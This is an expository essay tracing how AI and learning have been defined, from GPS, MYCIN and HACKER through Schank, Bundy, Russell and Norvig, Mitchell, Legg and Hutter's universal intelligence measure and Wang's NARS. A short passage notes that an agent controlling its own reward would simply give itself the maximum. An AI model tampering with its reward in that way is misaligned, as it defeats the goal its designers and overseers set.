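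Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver (GPS) compares an expression with the goal, finds a difference, and looks up a rule that reduces differences of that type. In his survey, Minsky works through an example from logic in which GPS has to turn "S and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and S".

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that GPS applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S and (not-P implies Q) | S is on the wrong side | "A and B" may become "B and A" |
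| (not-P implies Q) and S | "Implies" appears instead of "or" | "Not-A implies B" may become "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and S | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" may become "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and S | None | None |

GPS reduces the gap between its present state and its goal, as Wiener thought all purposeful systems did. Like a thermostat, it responds to the same gap in the same way each time, so it would go through the same three steps if given this problem again the next day. But Newell and Simon wanted it to learn. They took up the subject early, in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959), and Minsky describes a plan to have GPS work out for itself which differences matter in a new type of problem.

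To test GPS as a theory of human thinking, Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems. They ran GPS on the same problems and compared its trace, the record of the goals it adopted and the rules it tried, with transcripts of what the students had said. A program that solved every problem instantly would have failed this test, because students don't. The test compares the steps that lead to an answer, which the interrogator in Turing's game never sees.

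In one transcript, a student realised that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression and went back to correct it. GPS's trace contained no similar correction. The parts that did match are only modest evidence for the theory, because Newell and Simon had studied transcripts like these when they chose GPS's methods.

People also get better at logic problems with practice, so a theory of human problem solving has to account for learning, even if a useful machine could do without it. Anderson argued in *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) that Newell and Simon's later framework needed an additional concept of strength to explain this improvement and the variation in how people solve problems. The human-likeness criterion therefore requires learning only when the aim is to explain minds.

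### Rules written by hand

Expert systems were built to get tasks done. One of them, MYCIN, was developed in the 1970s by Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford to advise doctors on bacterial infections, using several hundred rules that specialists had helped to write. One rule assigned a strength of 0.7 to the evidence that the bacteria were *Bacteroides* if the patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. When two rules with strengths *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

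MYCIN did well with these rules. In a 1979 study, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had recommended them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But a specialist had chosen the 0.7 in the *Bacteroides* rule by judgment, and it would have stayed at 0.7 until a person changed it, even if the next fifty patients who fitted the rule had all had something else. In 1976 Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that let a specialist find the rule responsible for a bad conclusion and correct it.

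Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, said that companies selling expert systems were wrong to locate the AI in the "inference engine", a fairly simple piece of software that tested which conclusions followed from the rules. He thought the AI lay in working out what the experts knew and how to represent it, which people did. Scott's *Learning*, a paper at a 1983 AI conference, makes a similar point using the psychologist Donald Hebb's distinction between intelligent performance and the ability to acquire it. A program like MYCIN performs intelligently, but the ability to acquire that performance belongs to its designer.

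### Simon's doubt about learning machines

Simon's 1983 chapter *Why Should Machines Learn?* defined learning as a change that lets a system do better next time. Scott thought this definition too wide, because a man shaves better after changing his razor blade, but changing the blade is not learning. He also thought it too narrow, because people can learn things that never improve what they do. Readers of his paper learn that he was born on a Tuesday, but will probably never do anything better as a result. Excluding useless facts would not repair the definition, because we often don't know in advance which facts are useless. A visitor who notices a town's library learns where it is, even if nobody ever asks him for directions.

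Samuel's checkers program caused a different problem for Simon's definition. When it practised against weak opponents, it got better at beating them and worse at beating strong ones. By that definition, it had learned with respect to some games and not others, although all the games were the same type of task.

Scott proposed instead that learning is the organisation of experience, meaning any process by which a system builds a record of its past dealings with its surroundings that it can itself retrieve and interpret. This definition excludes the razor and includes the library. Whether it includes the perceptron is less clear, because the perceptron's weights are a sum of the cards it got wrong, and it cannot recover any single card from that sum. The definition does not depend on error, since the visitor who noticed the library had not made a mistake.

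In his chapter, Simon also asked whether machines need to learn as people do. Passing expertise from one person to another takes a long time, but a computer's knowledge can be copied to any number of other machines. It might therefore be better to program the knowledge in directly.

Scott replied that direct programming isn't easy either. It takes a specialist who has the knowledge and an engineer who can extract it from him, and the specialist may not know how he does his work. A chess grandmaster can't write down a procedure that reproduces his play. Human students cope because they build much of their own understanding by working on practice problems, so they usually learn a good deal even from a poor teacher.

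Schank's experience supports Scott. In 1978 his students at Yale wrote FRUMP, a program that extracted the gist of news stories in about fifty subject areas and succeeded with about 75% of them. He then hired people to add knowledge to it by hand, but after a year it was only slightly more robust. A later program, ATRANS, read only messages about international bank transfers, yet it took about thirty person-years to build, including a great deal of work on details such as the abbreviations of bank names.

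Scott argued that copying doesn't remove the need for learning, because a system has to acquire the knowledge before anyone can copy it. Simon conceded that learning would be necessary where a system was too complex for people to modify directly. Language models fit both arguments. Nobody could write their parameters by hand, so developers train them, but once a model is trained, its developer can run thousands of identical copies without training each one.

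### HACKER, a program that repaired its own plans

Some researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had wanted programs to learn long before this dispute. Minsky and Papert (1970) titled one section of their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* "Why We are Studying Knowledge and Learning". In 1973, their student Gerald Sussman finished HACKER, a program that planned how a simulated robot hand would move toy blocks and learned by debugging its plans.

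Suppose blocks A, B and C are all on the table, and HACKER has to put A on B and B on C. It has a procedure for putting one block on another, but has never combined two such goals.

1. HACKER searches its library of earlier solutions and finds none that fits.
2. It drafts a plan that puts A on B and then puts B on C. By default, it assumes that it can achieve the goals separately, in the order given.
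3. Small routines called critics check the draft for faults that HACKER has met before. They find none.
4. HACKER runs the plan cautiously, with a note of the purpose of each step. Once A is on B, it marks that result as protected, because it has to remain true until the end. But B must be clear before the hand can move it. The procedure starts to take A off B, and HACKER stops because this would break the protection.
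5. HACKER compares its notes with a short list of types of bug. This one fits the type that Sussman called "prerequisite clobbers brother goal": preparing for the second goal undoes the first.
6. The repair for that type is to change the order. HACKER puts B on C and then A on B, which works.
7. It replaces the particular blocks with variables and writes a new critic. Whenever a later draft puts *x* on *y* before putting *y* on *z*, the critic will reverse the steps before HACKER runs the plan.

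After one failure, HACKER could avoid the same mistake with any other three blocks. It could find the faulty step because it recorded the purpose of each step, whereas Ashby's homeostat had to replace its settings at random.

But Sussman supplied the types of bug and their repairs, so HACKER could not fix a fault of a type he had not foreseen. One example is the Sussman anomaly. Block C starts on top of A, B is on the table, and the goals are again to put A on B and B on C. If HACKER puts A on B first, it must later take A off to move B. If it puts B on C first, it must later take both of them off A. The short solution moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Reordering whole goals cannot produce this plan, because the plan starts on the first goal, completes the second, and then returns to the first.

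### Schank's definition and Bundy's reply

In *The Current State Of AI* (1983), Schank required every AI program to do what Sussman had attempted in the blocks world. He defined AI as the science of giving programs the ability "to change themselves for the better as a result of their own experiences", and remarked that this would disqualify most people in the field. Elsewhere in the article he described learning more loosely, as becoming different as a result of one's own actions. Samuel's program got worse in self-play, which would have met this looser description but not Schank's definition of AI.

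Schank included his own work in the criticism. He wrote that a program for understanding stories cannot be considered intelligent, however sophisticated it seems, if it reads the same story three times in a row without getting bored or noticing the repetition. He accepted that requiring programs to learn would have made little sense earlier, because researchers first had to find out how to represent what a program might learn. By 1983 he thought they knew enough about this, and that many of them were just applying old techniques to new subjects, for example by building an expert system for making paint.

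Schank argued that a serious AI program should predict how events will turn out. When a prediction fails, the program should recover, explain the failure, correct the rule that caused it and recognise the situation if it occurs again. He wanted one theory of this process to apply in every domain, including weather forecasting, chess and football coaching.

Bundy (1983), replying from the University of Edinburgh in *The Nature of AI*, counted four definitions of AI in Schank's article and rejected the one that requires learning. Bundy wrote that people who clarify a vague term may exclude some of its uses but must pay some attention to what most people mean by it. Otherwise they end up like Humpty Dumpty, for whom words meant whatever he wanted. Schank's definition excluded most existing work in AI, and Bundy asked what we should call that work instead.

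Bundy could make sense of the definition only as part of a plan to build a complete artificial person. People learn, so the machine must learn, but by the same reasoning it must also sing and dance. He thought such a definition would exclude every program likely to exist in the next hundred years. He also thought that building only complex, integrated systems would be bad method, because researchers need to study individual techniques as well as ways of combining them.

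Bundy defined mainstream AI as the investigation of computational techniques that have the potential for exhibiting intelligent behaviour. He compared it to applied mathematics, which studies methods that physicists and engineers then use. On this view, even another rule-based system can be a contribution if it reveals a limit of the technique. Bundy's example was the trouble Max Bramer had trying to rebuild MYCIN with EMYCIN, a general tool derived from it. Under Schank's definition, researchers would get no credit for such a result.

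In a 1991 paper, Schank still held that real AI means a machine that learns. He compared a program that never changes to a dog that doesn't learn from its mistakes, which its owner would call dumb. But he admitted that by this definition nobody had yet done any AI, though he listed Sussman's work among some interesting attempts. In the same paper, he wrote of his own institute's educational software that "Everything we do is AI". The two statements are consistent only if "AI" means a research goal in the first and the field's ordinary work in the second.

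Bundy's objection from usage was strong in 1983 but is much weaker now. Developers train most of the systems that people now call AI, so a definition that requires learning fits usage fairly well if training counts as a program's own experience. If the program must keep improving in use, the objection still holds, because people also call frozen language models AI. His question about what to call the excluded work also still needs an answer. It would be strange to leave GPS and MYCIN out of a history of AI, and AI courses still teach search methods that do not learn.

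The comparison with singing and dancing was weak from the start, because learning can give a program abilities that its programmers left out, perhaps including singing, while singing does not give it any other abilities.

Bundy's advice to divide and conquer was sound, but it doesn't count against the definition, because a researcher can work on one part of an AI system without claiming that the part is itself AI. Schank also had good reason to be wary of perfecting the parts first, since the finished system might not need them. This happened in machine translation, where models trained as a whole have largely replaced chains of separately built grammars and dictionaries.

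Modern training satisfies Schank's definition more easily than his requirements for handling error. It adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change in it would reduce the penalty. This attributes an error to billions of parameters, but it does not produce the kind of explanation that HACKER stored with its repairs. Modern training comes closer to the single method Schank hoped for, since developers use much the same procedure to train programs that forecast the weather, play chess and write text.

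### Why whatever works stops being called AI

One problem Schank raised in 1983 was that what counted as "AI" kept changing. If AI means getting a machine to do what only people could do before, a program stops being AI as soon as it succeeds, because the task is no longer unique to people. Bundy agreed that this made the definition unsatisfactory.

Schank's examples in 1991 were chess programs and programs that read printed characters, both of which researchers had once considered AI. By then most people no longer did, and toy shops sold chess programs. Schank's explanation was partly that people get used to what a machine can do. He wrote that they also confuse doing something intelligent with being a model of human intelligence, which these programs clearly were not. He added that most of the work of making a prototype reliable is ordinary software engineering, so it doesn't feel like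 AI even to the programmers doing it.

These reasons suggest that the public was being unfair, but Schank also saw a case against the chess programs. Researchers had taken up chess hoping to learn about problem solving in general. The successful programs worked by searching huge numbers of moves at high speed, which in his view revealed nothing about how people think or how to build other intelligent programs. People who stopped calling them AI may have been disappointed by the method rather than raising their standard for AI.

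Schank judged the method by whether it would scale up. At Yale he had met a colleague whose program could recognise the spoken numbers from one to ten. If it compared each sound with ten stored patterns, Schank didn't consider it AI, because the same approach to all of English would need hundreds of thousands of patterns. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program that took typed instructions about toy blocks, had worked on 31 sentences. A programmer could match that many sentences to responses in a day, so the test was whether it could also handle new ones. But this test also depends on the state of technology. By 1991 Schank could imagine a computer that stored a pattern for every English word, and he declined to say whether it would be AI.

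In the abstract of the published version, Schank says that a program exhibiting AI can change as a result of interactions with its user, and would have to process hundreds or thousands of examples. Such a program would remain AI after people got used to it, because it would still be learning. The chess program in the toy shop also remains AI under Minsky's definition, because playing chess still takes intelligence when a person does it. Under Schank's definition, however, it was never AI if its rules never changed, even when it was new and beat everyone in the laboratory.

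## 1995 to 2007: AI defined by rational action and measured performance

### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

Schank's learning criterion did not become standard. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* defines the field by how well systems act, and more than 600 universities and colleges adopted its first edition (1995). In the second edition, Russell and Norvig sort definitions from eight textbooks by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether they compare a system with people or with an ideal called rationality. A system is rational if it does the right thing given what it knows.

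| Kind of definition | One textbook's version | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking like people | Making machines with minds, literally | Comparing GPS's trace with what students said |
| Acting like people | Making computers do things that people currently do better | Turing's imitation game |
| Thinking rationally | Studying the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason and act | Proving conclusions from logical premises |
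| Acting rationally | Designing intelligent agents | Russell and Norvig's own approach |

Only one of the eight definitions mentions learning, and it lists learning after decision-making and problem solving. Under the second definition in the table, a program stops being AI as soon as it outperforms people, which is the fault Schank complained about.

Russell and Norvig chose to define AI by rational action. They thought it more general than correct reasoning, because an agent must often act when it can't prove what the right action is, and because some good actions involve no reasoning, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. They also thought it a clearer standard than human behaviour, which evolved to suit one particular environment. They compared AI with aviation, where the Wright brothers succeeded after they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and where engineering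 textbooks don't define the goal as building machines indistinguishable from birds.

The comparison with the Wrights' aircraft is a fair criticism of imitation, but it makes rational action look easier to judge than it is. Anyone could see whether the aircraft had left the ground, whereas judging whether an agent has done the right thing requires someone to say first what it should achieve.

### Learning where the designer's knowledge runs out

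Russell and Norvig give learning a supporting role, as a way of "extending the reach of the designer into unknown environments". Slides from a 2006 course at the University of Washington give the underlying definition, in which a rational agent takes the action with the best expected score on its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. The agent is also autonomous if it can learn to make up for built-in knowledge that is incomplete or wrong.

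The benefits calculator can therefore act rationally without learning, even if its programmers entered the wrong income limit, because it does the best it can with its built-in knowledge. But it lacks autonomy, because it never receives evidence about its payments.

This approach turns the dispute between Simon and Scott into a practical question about each task. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, another textbook, makes the same division. Sometimes a designer has a good model of the agent and its surroundings and can supply the knowledge directly, but often the agent has to get it from data or past experience. If designers hardly ever know enough, as Schank could reply, then learning is necessary because the world is hard to describe, not because of what "AI" means.

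Russell and Norvig admit that no agent can always do the right thing in a complicated environment, because working it out takes too much computation. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian blamed this impossible standard for a wide gap between theory and practice in AI, and proposed bounded optimality instead. Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence* (2017) that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, and that one of these, or a small group of equivalent ones, does better than the rest in the environments where people intend to use it. Bounded optimality means aiming for that program, which need not be one that learns. Learning uses time and memory, so for a thermostat with a tiny chip in a house that never changes, the best program may be a fixed rule.

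### Mitchell's definition and the choice of a measure

A performance measure is also central to the best-known definition of machine learning, the branch of AI that studies how programs learn. Mitchell (1997), in the textbook *Machine Learning*, describes learning as improving with experience at some task. KDnuggets' *A Concise Explanation of Learning Algorithms with the Mitchell Paradigm* (2018) quotes the full version, in which a program learns from experience E if E makes it better at a class of tasks T, as judged by a performance measure P.

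Mitchell's definition resembles Simon's but avoids two of Scott's objections. The man with the new razor blade has not learned, because his shaving improved without any new experience. The definition can also handle Samuel's program, which got better against weak players and worse against strong ones, because it defines learning only with respect to a particular performance measure, P.

For the spam filter, T is labelling incoming messages, E is the record of messages that users moved, and P might be the share of messages labelled correctly. Suppose the filter's operator tests it on 1,000 messages, 200 of them spam, before and after a month of retraining.

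| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate messages blocked | 2 | 10 |
| Spam messages let through | 40 | 15 |
| Messages labelled correctly | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Penalty at 10 points per blocked legitimate message and 1 per spam message let through | 60 | 115 |

The filter has learned if P is the share of correct labels, but the same month of experience has made it worse if P is the penalty. Someone who has lost a job offer in the spam folder will prefer the penalty. However, the operator chooses P, and Mitchell's definition allows either choice.

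Whoever chooses the performance measure P also decides what counts as an error. In an example from the University of Washington slides, a vacuum cleaner's measure could include the dirt it picks up, the time and electricity it uses, and the noise it makes. If the designer leaves out noise, waking a baby is not an error, and the machine will not learn from experience to avoid it. Russell later went further and criticised giving machines fixed objectives.

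Mitchell's definition does not require an improvement to last. By that definition, a language model with fixed weights has learned within a conversation if it does better after a complaint and the performance measure, P, reflects what the user wanted.

### Every environment at once

Mitchell leaves T and P open, so his definition can't rank a chess program against a spam filter. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by measuring performance at every task a computer could simulate. They started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, many of which mention learning. One was "the capacity to acquire capacity". Their own summary defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which leaves out learning.

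Legg and Hutter deliberately left learning out of their definition. They regarded intelligence as the effect of capacities such as learning, planning and reasoning, and didn't specify which ones an agent must have. But they expected an agent to need learning to do well in environments that nobody had described to it. They also criticised ordinary intelligence tests for asking one-off questions, which can underrate a fast learner with little schooling. They preferred tests that give feedback after each attempt, so that the person has to use it in the next.

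In their framework, the environment repeatedly sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads will come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so an agent that notices the bias can double its average winnings by switching its guess from one to two.

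Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ

- π (pi) is the agent's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. The sum includes every such rule that a computer could calculate, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1.
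- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. A regular pattern has low complexity even if it is long, because a short loop can print a trillion zeros.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit halves it, so an environment of 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 30.
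- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, which they call universal intelligence.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

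They wanted to reward good decisions, even when they turn out badly. In another of their games, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and gives the player each one they say yes to. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time by the thirteenth note, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Luck of this kind has little effect on a score that combines many environments.

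### Why the measure favours learning

Suppose there are only two environments, with equal weights and 100 turns each. One gives a point whenever the agent goes left, and the other whenever it goes right. (Dividing every reward by 100 would keep the totals within Legg and Hutter's limit of 1, without changing the ranking.)

| Policy | Points where left pays | Points where right pays | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
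| Always go left | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Start left, and switch after any unrewarded turn | 100 | 99 | 99.5 |

In the environment where going right is rewarded, the second policy makes one mistake and then goes right for the other 99 turns. It scores almost twice as much as the first policy because it learns from that mistake, even though the formula has no term for learning.

Learning does not help in every environment. In a hypothetical third environment, going left earns a point only on even-numbered turns, and going right never earns anything. Always going left collects 50 points. The switching policy goes left on turn 1, gets nothing, and so switches every turn. It collects 0 points because it goes right on every turn when going left would have earned one. If all three environments have equal weight, switching still wins by 199 points to 150, but enough environments like the third would reverse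 the result.

Critics of the measure cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which, roughly, no method does better on average than any other when all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply, because they give environments different weights.

The formula represents every agent as a fixed rule, π, that takes the whole history as its input, so the switching policy can be described as learning even though its rule never changes. A frozen model that makes good use of a long conversation and a model that updates its parameters after each turn will get the same score if they act the same way. So would an impossibly large table that listed the right action for every history. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that a machine could pass Turing's test without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent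 works as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

The measure ranks systems lower if they are good at only one thing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, then chooses the best one 90% of the time and a random one 10%.

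Planning raises the score too. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb up for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and earns 16 times the reward for resting one turn. The simple program usually rests because it considers only the next reward, while a program that estimates the next two will climb.

### Can anyone calculate the score?

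No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no one can check for every regularity. If they defined it by a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

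Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score from a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. If a tester went through the environments in order, from short programs to long ones, the agent might learn the order. Legg and Hutter would therefore reset the agent each time, which would erase what it had learned even though the test rewards learning. Legg and Veness (2011) later attempted a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

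The distinction between a definition and a test is a good reply to the objection that the formula is meaningless. It is less helpful for deciding which of two real systems is more intelligent, because the answer will depend on the approximation used.

### The choice of reference machine

The score also depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be longer on another. K can differ only by a limited amount between any two reference machines, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They acknowledged that the choice could change how agents rank and that nobody had found an elegant solution.

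Even a few bits can matter, because K is in the exponent. Suppose that on some reference machine the environment that rewards going right is seven bits simpler than the one that rewards going left, so it has 128 times the weight. A policy of always going right then scores 128 × 100, or 12,800. A policy that starts left and switches if left isn't rewarded scores 100 + 128 × 99, or 12,772. The policy that never learns scores higher because the choice of machine already favors going right.

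Hutter later helped to show how serious the general problem is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective". They also study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which weights every environment consistent with its history by simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the measure, but an unlucky choice of reference machine can make it behave very badly. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal if we consider all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart.

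Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but those at or below 100 bits determine almost all of the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

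A person choosing a system for a particular job may not care how it performs in most environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that on Earth, agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth will do better than AIXI. Nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Built-in knowledge helps the passenger, but it makes skill a doubtful sign of intelligence, as the AI researcher François Chollet later argued.

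### Intelligence as collecting reward

Legg and Hutter's measure equates intelligence with collecting reward. They say this is less restrictive than it sounds, because a tester can reward an agent for winning a game or solving a puzzle, just as a trainer can use the same treats to teach an animal different tricks. They accept that an agent might be intelligent without pursuing any goal, but think its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

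This measure does not account for agents whose goals differ from the tester's. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the lowest possible score goes to AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises expected reward instead of maximising it. To do so, it has to understand its environment as well as AIXI does. A student who gets all hundred questions wrong on a true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers, but this measure would score him below someone who guessed. It therefore measures how well an agent serves the tester's goal, which is only one part of what people mean by intelligence.

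Legg and Hutter also recognise that their framework would become meaningless if an agent controlled its own reward, since the perfect agent would give itself the maximum. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. But then someone has to design the goal system, which is the same problem as choosing P, and the one Wiener raised with his bottle factory.

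## 2008 to 2019: AI defined by adaptation, explanation and efficient learning

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the capacity to adapt to one's environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This makes both learning and limited resources essential, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out learning and puts no limit on how much computing an agent may do. AIXI doesn't meet Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power. It basically evaluates every possibility and picks the best, which Wang says people don't usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

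In Wang's sense, a system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run that procedure. A program that plans a courier's round of 20 addresses by comparing every possible order has sufficient knowledge but insufficient resources. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so checking a billion a second would take 77 years.

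Wang breaks the phrase down into three conditions:

- The system is finite. Its speed and memory stay roughly constant, so it has to decide how to spend them.
- It works in real time. New tasks arrive while it is busy with old ones, and answers lose value as time passes. A perfect route is no use to the courier after the shops have closed.
- It is open. Nobody has restricted the content of its tasks or of what it may be told, so a customer may ask the courier to deliver a piano, and today's news may contradict what the system believed yesterday.

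These conditions describe the system's situation as a whole. Some of its tasks may still be easy.

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and to divide limited resources among unlimited demands. It has to happen within the lifetime of one system, which rules out evolution. Schank and Mitchell both required improvement, but Wang counts a sensible adjustment as adaptive even if the future turns out to be unlike the past and the adjustment makes things worse. Wang's version is easier to apply while a system is running, since nobody has to wait to see whether a change helped, but whoever applies it must be able to tell which adjustments were sensible given the system's past.

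Wang considers fixed ability the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in machines. The thermostat and the benefits calculator therefore have no intelligence. The spam filter adapts but isn't open, because it only sorts mail. A frozen language model accepts almost any request, but its parameters never change.

It is harder to say whether the frozen model with a notes file qualifies. Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), also has built-in rules of inference that stay mostly fixed, while its beliefs, goals and skills come mainly from experience and remain open to revision. The frozen parameters could serve as those rules and the file as NARS's memory. But the file would then have to hold most of what the system knows, which is not true of present-day language models.

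NARS stores how much evidence it has for each belief. If *w* observations bear on a belief and *w*⁺ of them support it, the belief has a frequency of *w*⁺/*w* and, with the usual settings, a confidence of *w*/(*w* + 1). After one white swan, NARS would give "swans are white" a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. After nine white swans and a black one, the frequency would be 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. The black swan lowers the frequency, but NARS keeps the belief, and no number of swans can raise the confidence to 1.

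### Wang's tests and his critics

Wang judges definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up for defining probability. A good definition should resemble common usage, be exact, lead to fruitful research and be simple. To meet the first requirement, a definition of intelligence must include ordinary people, leave room for animals and machines, and exclude a program that sorts a list. Definitions based on the brain or on human behaviour leave too little room for machines. Those based on solving hard problems leave unclear which problems need intelligence. Wang accepts that the requirements can conflict and that researchers will weight them differently, so he doesn't claim his definition is the only correct one.

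A survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis gives some evidence about common usage. They collected hundreds of definitions and asked people how far they agreed with a selection. OpenNARS's *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* reports that the 567 participants agreed with Wang's definition more than any other, though some disputed its condition about resources. The OpenNARS project develops Wang's program, so it has an interest in the result. The definition could also have ranked first even if many participants disagreed with it, and people who choose to answer a survey about definitions may not be typical of the field.

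In 2020 Monett, Lewis and Kristinn Thórisson edited an issue of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in which other researchers commented on Wang's article. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, argues that the definition fails Wang's own requirement of exactness, because "insufficient knowledge and resources" becomes clear only after two and a half pages of explanation. Stone also objects to using any narrow definition to decide what counts as AI, and would rather let several coexist, as Bundy did in his reply to Schank. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, criticises Wang for defining intelligence but not AI, and proposes to define AI as computational cognition.

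Stone's first point is correct but not very damaging, because most exact definitions, including Mitchell's, need some explanation. His second point is stronger, because Wang meant his definition to set a research goal, and a field can have more than one goal.

If intelligence requires working with insufficient resources, the courier's program would seem to become less intelligent when moved to a much faster computer that could compare every route in a second. Wang anticipates a version of this objection. He replies that the insufficiency concerns the system's overall situation, so an open system with more resources will still meet tasks that exceed them. This is a good answer for a courier that may be given unfamiliar jobs, such as delivering a piano, but it doesn't explain why a system that does one difficult thing well should get no credit for intelligence.

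Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, use bees to make this point, since bees' navigation seems intelligent even where their resources are sufficient for it. They think success at tasks should count for more. Wang could consistently call the fixed part of the bee's ability instinct and the part it learns, such as the position of a new patch of flowers, intelligence. But few people who admire the bee's navigation would divide it that way.

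Wang's definition does not mention goals either. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, a blog post by mkschleg, summarises a commentary by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who preferred McCarthy's description of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Without a goal, it is hard to say which experiences are errors. Wang's system, NARS, does have goals, so the disagreement is about what belongs in the definition, not how to build the system.

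On safety, Wang concludes that regulators should distinguish between systems whose behaviour is fixed by their designers and systems that acquire most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, after they start to run. This is sensible, since tests before release reveal less about the second kind. He also concludes that his definition rules out a superintelligence beyond human understanding. In his view, machines may become better than us at solving some problems, but they will still follow principles that we understood well enough to build in.

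The second conclusion doesn't follow, because understanding how a system learns is different from knowing what it has learned, as Turing had noticed. Wang himself says that NARS may take a different path and reach a different answer when someone gives it the same task twice, because its experience has changed. So its designer could know every rule of inference and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

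### Conjecture and criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper would have disagreed with the way NARS handles the black swan. He thought that no number of white swans supports the claim that all swans are white, while a single black one refutes it. Knowledge therefore can't grow by accumulating favourable evidence. In Popper's view we guess, and then try to find out where the guess is wrong. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he summarised the process as

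P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

A problem (P₁) leads to a tentative theory (TT), the elimination of errors (EE) removes its faults, and this leaves a new problem (P₂).

Eliminating an error can take as much invention as making the original guess. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. They kept the theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed from its predicted path too, so they guessed that another planet orbited near the Sun, but it didn't exist. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's theory. The two errors looked alike, and the measurements didn't show whether to keep the theory or replace it.

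Popper thought that every organism, even an amoeba, learns by trial and error. An amoeba that guesses wrong may die, whereas a scientist can write a theory down and let other people criticise it. Ashby's homeostat, which switches at random, also fits Popper's scheme, so the scheme alone is too broad to define AI. A definition would also have to explain what makes a guess worth criticising.

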